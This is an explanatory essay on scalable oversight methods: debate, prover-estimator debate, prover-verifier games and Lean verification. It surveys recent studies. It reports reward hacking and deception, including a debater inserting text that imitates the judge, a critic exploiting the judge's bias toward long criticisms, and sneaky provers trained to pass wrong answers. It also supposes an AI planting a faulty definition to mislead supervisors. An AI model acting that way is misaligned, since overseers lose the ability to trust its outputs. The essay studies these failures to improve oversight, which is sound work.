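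Unlike OSVerify, Lean never accepts a false theorem if its kernel is sound, but it rejects every correct argument that isn't a complete formal proof. OSVerify accepts most correct arguments, but also many wrong ones. In the example above, only about one in 45 of the solutions that pass is correct, so passing isn't a good enough reason to believe a result. The two methods could work well together if people used a filter like OSVerify to choose which manuscripts are worth formalizing.

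### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions that a person can't judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The judge must be able to decide the last small point that the two sides still dispute, but doesn't need to know the answer to the original question.

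Their example is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice, one of the AI systems, claims there are 169. She also has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. To make the total 169, she must give a wrong figure for at least one half, and her opponent Bob says which. They split that half in the same way and repeat the process. After about ten rounds, Alice and Bob are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and whether that number is prime. For primes of up to 100 digits, 333 rounds would be enough, although nobody could count those primes one by one.

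Irving and colleagues explain what debate adds by comparing two classes of problems, NP and the larger PSPACE. If one AI gives an answer with its evidence, a judge with limited time can settle problems in NP, such as whether a sudoku has a solution. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. The judge sees only one line of argument, but if a different line would have exposed a lie, a strong opponent would have chosen it.

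Whether this works with real AI and real people depends on the proposal's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the example, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice got wrong, which could take an impossible amount of computing for very large numbers. The original theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops this assumption for arguments that an AI can write out in full. In outline, Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so a 1,000-page contract would need no more than a ten-page one.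 But the AI has to write out its reasoning in enough detail that people could check all of it, given enough time.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A debate takes less work if Alice explains only the points that Bob disputes, but this allows a trick called an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trick with a huge number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains an actual factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

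In their alternative, prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice earns points if she correctly calls one of his estimates too high or too low. If exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then can't identify a bad estimate, so her trick gains her very little. The human judge checks only the small claim at the end of the debate.

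The theory guarantees that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from winning without much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her claims have little effect on her conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of 100 claims is false isn't very stable, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. The method therefore suits a conclusion backed by many separate studies better than a long mathematical proof. Lean is better for the proof because it can check every step.

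Debate also requires two AI systems of similar ability, one of which tells the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI is sometimes enough. Suppose a conclusion depends on many thousands of human judgements and would change only if at least 1% of them were wrong. If that many are wrong, a judge who checks 500 at random has an over 99% chance of finding a wrong one. The full method also requires the AI to prove that it combined the judgements correctly. But spot checks don't help if one wrong judgement can reverse the conclusion, and no method of this kind works for every problem.

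### Training AI to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, to convince a smaller model, the verifier. In its helpful role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that did so. The researchers trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

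In an idealized version of this game, when neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the verifier accepts the helpful solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every wrong solution. The proof assumes that the prover can learn every possible strategy, which real models can't do.

In the experiment, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, even though the prover had trained against an AI verifier. They got worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a drop in performance that the researchers call a legibility tax.

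*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid that loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. In early experiments the rewriting didn't reduce accuracy, but the researchers haven't yet measured how much it helps people. Autoformalization divides the work similarly when it starts from a finished proof, but the kernel checks the rewritten version.

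### Does debate work in practice?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from human judges. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

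Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison test, a single AI argued for one of the two statements, and the judge could question it. Accuracy in that test went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a meaningful change. Anyone who relies on one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as those judges.

This is a real improvement, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that difference could easily be chance.

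Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and added a critic that could agree or disagree with each proposed answer. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

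The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

These experiments used models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model through debate. In their experiment at Google DeepMind, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played two roles, solving competition-style mathematics problems as Alice and criticizing the solutions as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the debates without seeing the correct answers.

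Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting text that imitated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, she did this in almost every solution. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and Alice kept most of her accuracy gains. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

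Bob also learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer criticisms. In early trials he won almost every debate, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit may stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Lean's kernel doesn't accept a proof because it is long or emphatic, though the kernel can have bugs that a model might learn to exploit.

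### What a theorem about debate leaves out

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* argues that theoretical AI safety research could revive because AI would improve especially quickly at formally verified mathematics. The prediction about mathematics has come true. AI can probably now prove many theorems about methods like debate, but someone still has to decide whether those theorems describe real training.

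Researchers formalized one such theorem well before the Fermat run. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a Lean proof of the main result about doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human judges. Irving (2023) announced the proof to other Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper behind it "just a baby step".

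In this theorem, an answer is correct if human judgement, applied to every step, would support it. If people share a mistaken belief, a mistaken answer may count as correct. The theorem shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. Checking the proof in Lean can't reveal either limitation, since the proof is valid.

Prover-estimator debate is a second cautionary example. An earlier version of its main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found the mistake, and a July 2026 version corrects it. A complete formalization might have exposed the problem sooner, because Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof of a false theorem. *Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) had already formalized a related result about estimates that an opponent can't tell from the truth, but that result doesn't involve stability. Even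 the corrected definition may not fit the arguments AI systems actually make.

### An AI claims that its training method is safe

Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to train its successor, based on prover-estimator debate, and claims that the successor will be safe. No single check can settle this, because the claim has several parts:

| Part of the claim | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The training code follows the protocol | A proof, if someone has written a specification |
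| If the theorem's conditions hold, more than 95% of answers will be correct | A proof |
| Training ends near an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy | Measurement, such as debates between versions from different stages of training |
| The arguments are stable, and the AI can answer the smaller questions they depend on | Measurement |
| The test questions resemble those the successor will face | Judgement, with help from measurement |
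| A model with this error rate is safe to use | Judgement |

Using the proved parts may require very demanding measurements. Suppose the arguments go five levels deep, and a small doubt about each claim can cause up to four times as much doubt about the conclusion. The theorem then guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct only if its conditions on stability and answerable questions hold for all but about one question in 410,000. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need to check about 1.2 million randomly chosen questions and find no failures. They would also need a reliable way to recognize a failure.

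The theorem limits only the average error rate, not which questions the successor gets wrong. If it answered a million questions, nearly 50,000 answers could be wrong. Those errors might all be on harmless trivia, or they might include every question about whether the successor should have more power. Someone has to judge which mistakes matter most and whether the tests would reveal them.

Elasky and colleagues note a similar limit in an earlier safety case, a structured argument that debate training would help produce honest AI. That argument depends on debate providing a trustworthy reward, and on the assumptions that training settles down, explores enough different behaviour and avoids obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues tested only whether debate gives a weaker judge more accurate information, and only on problems with known answers.

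Proving what can be proved is still useful. If Lean has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, reviewers can spend their time on the assumptions. They also know what to measure, which they might not if the AI had given them only a persuasive essay.

### Does training on checked proofs help elsewhere?

A model trained on Lean proofs gets no reward for a proof that only looks correct, as long as the kernel has no bugs the model can exploit. The model might learn to check its own work, even on tasks without a checker. It might also learn to do whatever passes the checker, and give answers that only look correct on tasks without one.

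Experiments with related kinds of training give some support to each possibility. Kirchner and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. But training against a small AI verifier made solutions easier to judge for people as well as for the verifier.

Kenton and colleagues found that the model trained on correct answers was the most accurate on new problems. However, its rewards differed much more between new and training problems than those of models trained with an AI judge, and they don't know why. All the problems were mathematical, so the results don't show how such a model would behave when giving medical advice, for example.

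Another result suggests that rewards can change a model's behaviour on the task it trains on. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Correct answers were an easier way to win, so the result isn't evidence of a general commitment to honesty.

None of these experiments trained a model on Lean proofs and then measured its honesty on other tasks. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with rewards from Lean and the other with rewards from an AI judge. They could then ask both copies questions outside mathematics and compare how often each invents a source or admits that it doesn't know. Until such tests show a clear benefit, success in Lean is weak evidence that a model is trustworthy elsewhere. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, which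 predicts that AI will cheat Lean, also says that models are already misaligned in subtle ways that matter for safety.

### What if AI writes the formal statements too?

A supervisor who doesn't know Lean may ask one AI to write a formal statement and another to review it. The supervisor is then trusting AI again, but for much less, because the kernel still checks the proof. The AIs only have to get the audit surface right, meaning the main statement and the definitions it uses.

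Spot checks are a poor way to supervise the specification. Chen, Kalai and Xi's method works when a few mistakes can't change the result, but a single wrong definition can change what a theorem means, and an AI could deliberately use one to mislead its supervisors. If a specification has 1,000 definitions and one is wrong, a person who reads 100 at random has only a 10% chance of seeing it.

More AI reviewers may help, but they can share the writer's blind spots and make the supervisor less careful. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two pairings where debate didn't help, the AI judges checked the answers much less often once a critic joined. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that people benefit from hearing two sides, but the judges in that study read short arguments about science, not Lean definitions.

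AI reviewers are most useful when they give a person a small, concrete question to decide. For example, a reviewer could object that the faulty definition of even numbers as multiples of three excludes 4, and Lean could confirm it. The supervisor would then only have to decide whether 4 should count as even. That requires no knowledge of Lean and, unlike relying on a read-back, no trust in the reviewer.

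This works only if a reviewer finds the right example and the supervisor knows what the answer should be. Nearly everyone knows that 4 is even, but if the disputed definition says which actions by an AI system count as harmful, people may disagree about whether the action in the example is harmful, and a proof checker can't settle that disagreement.
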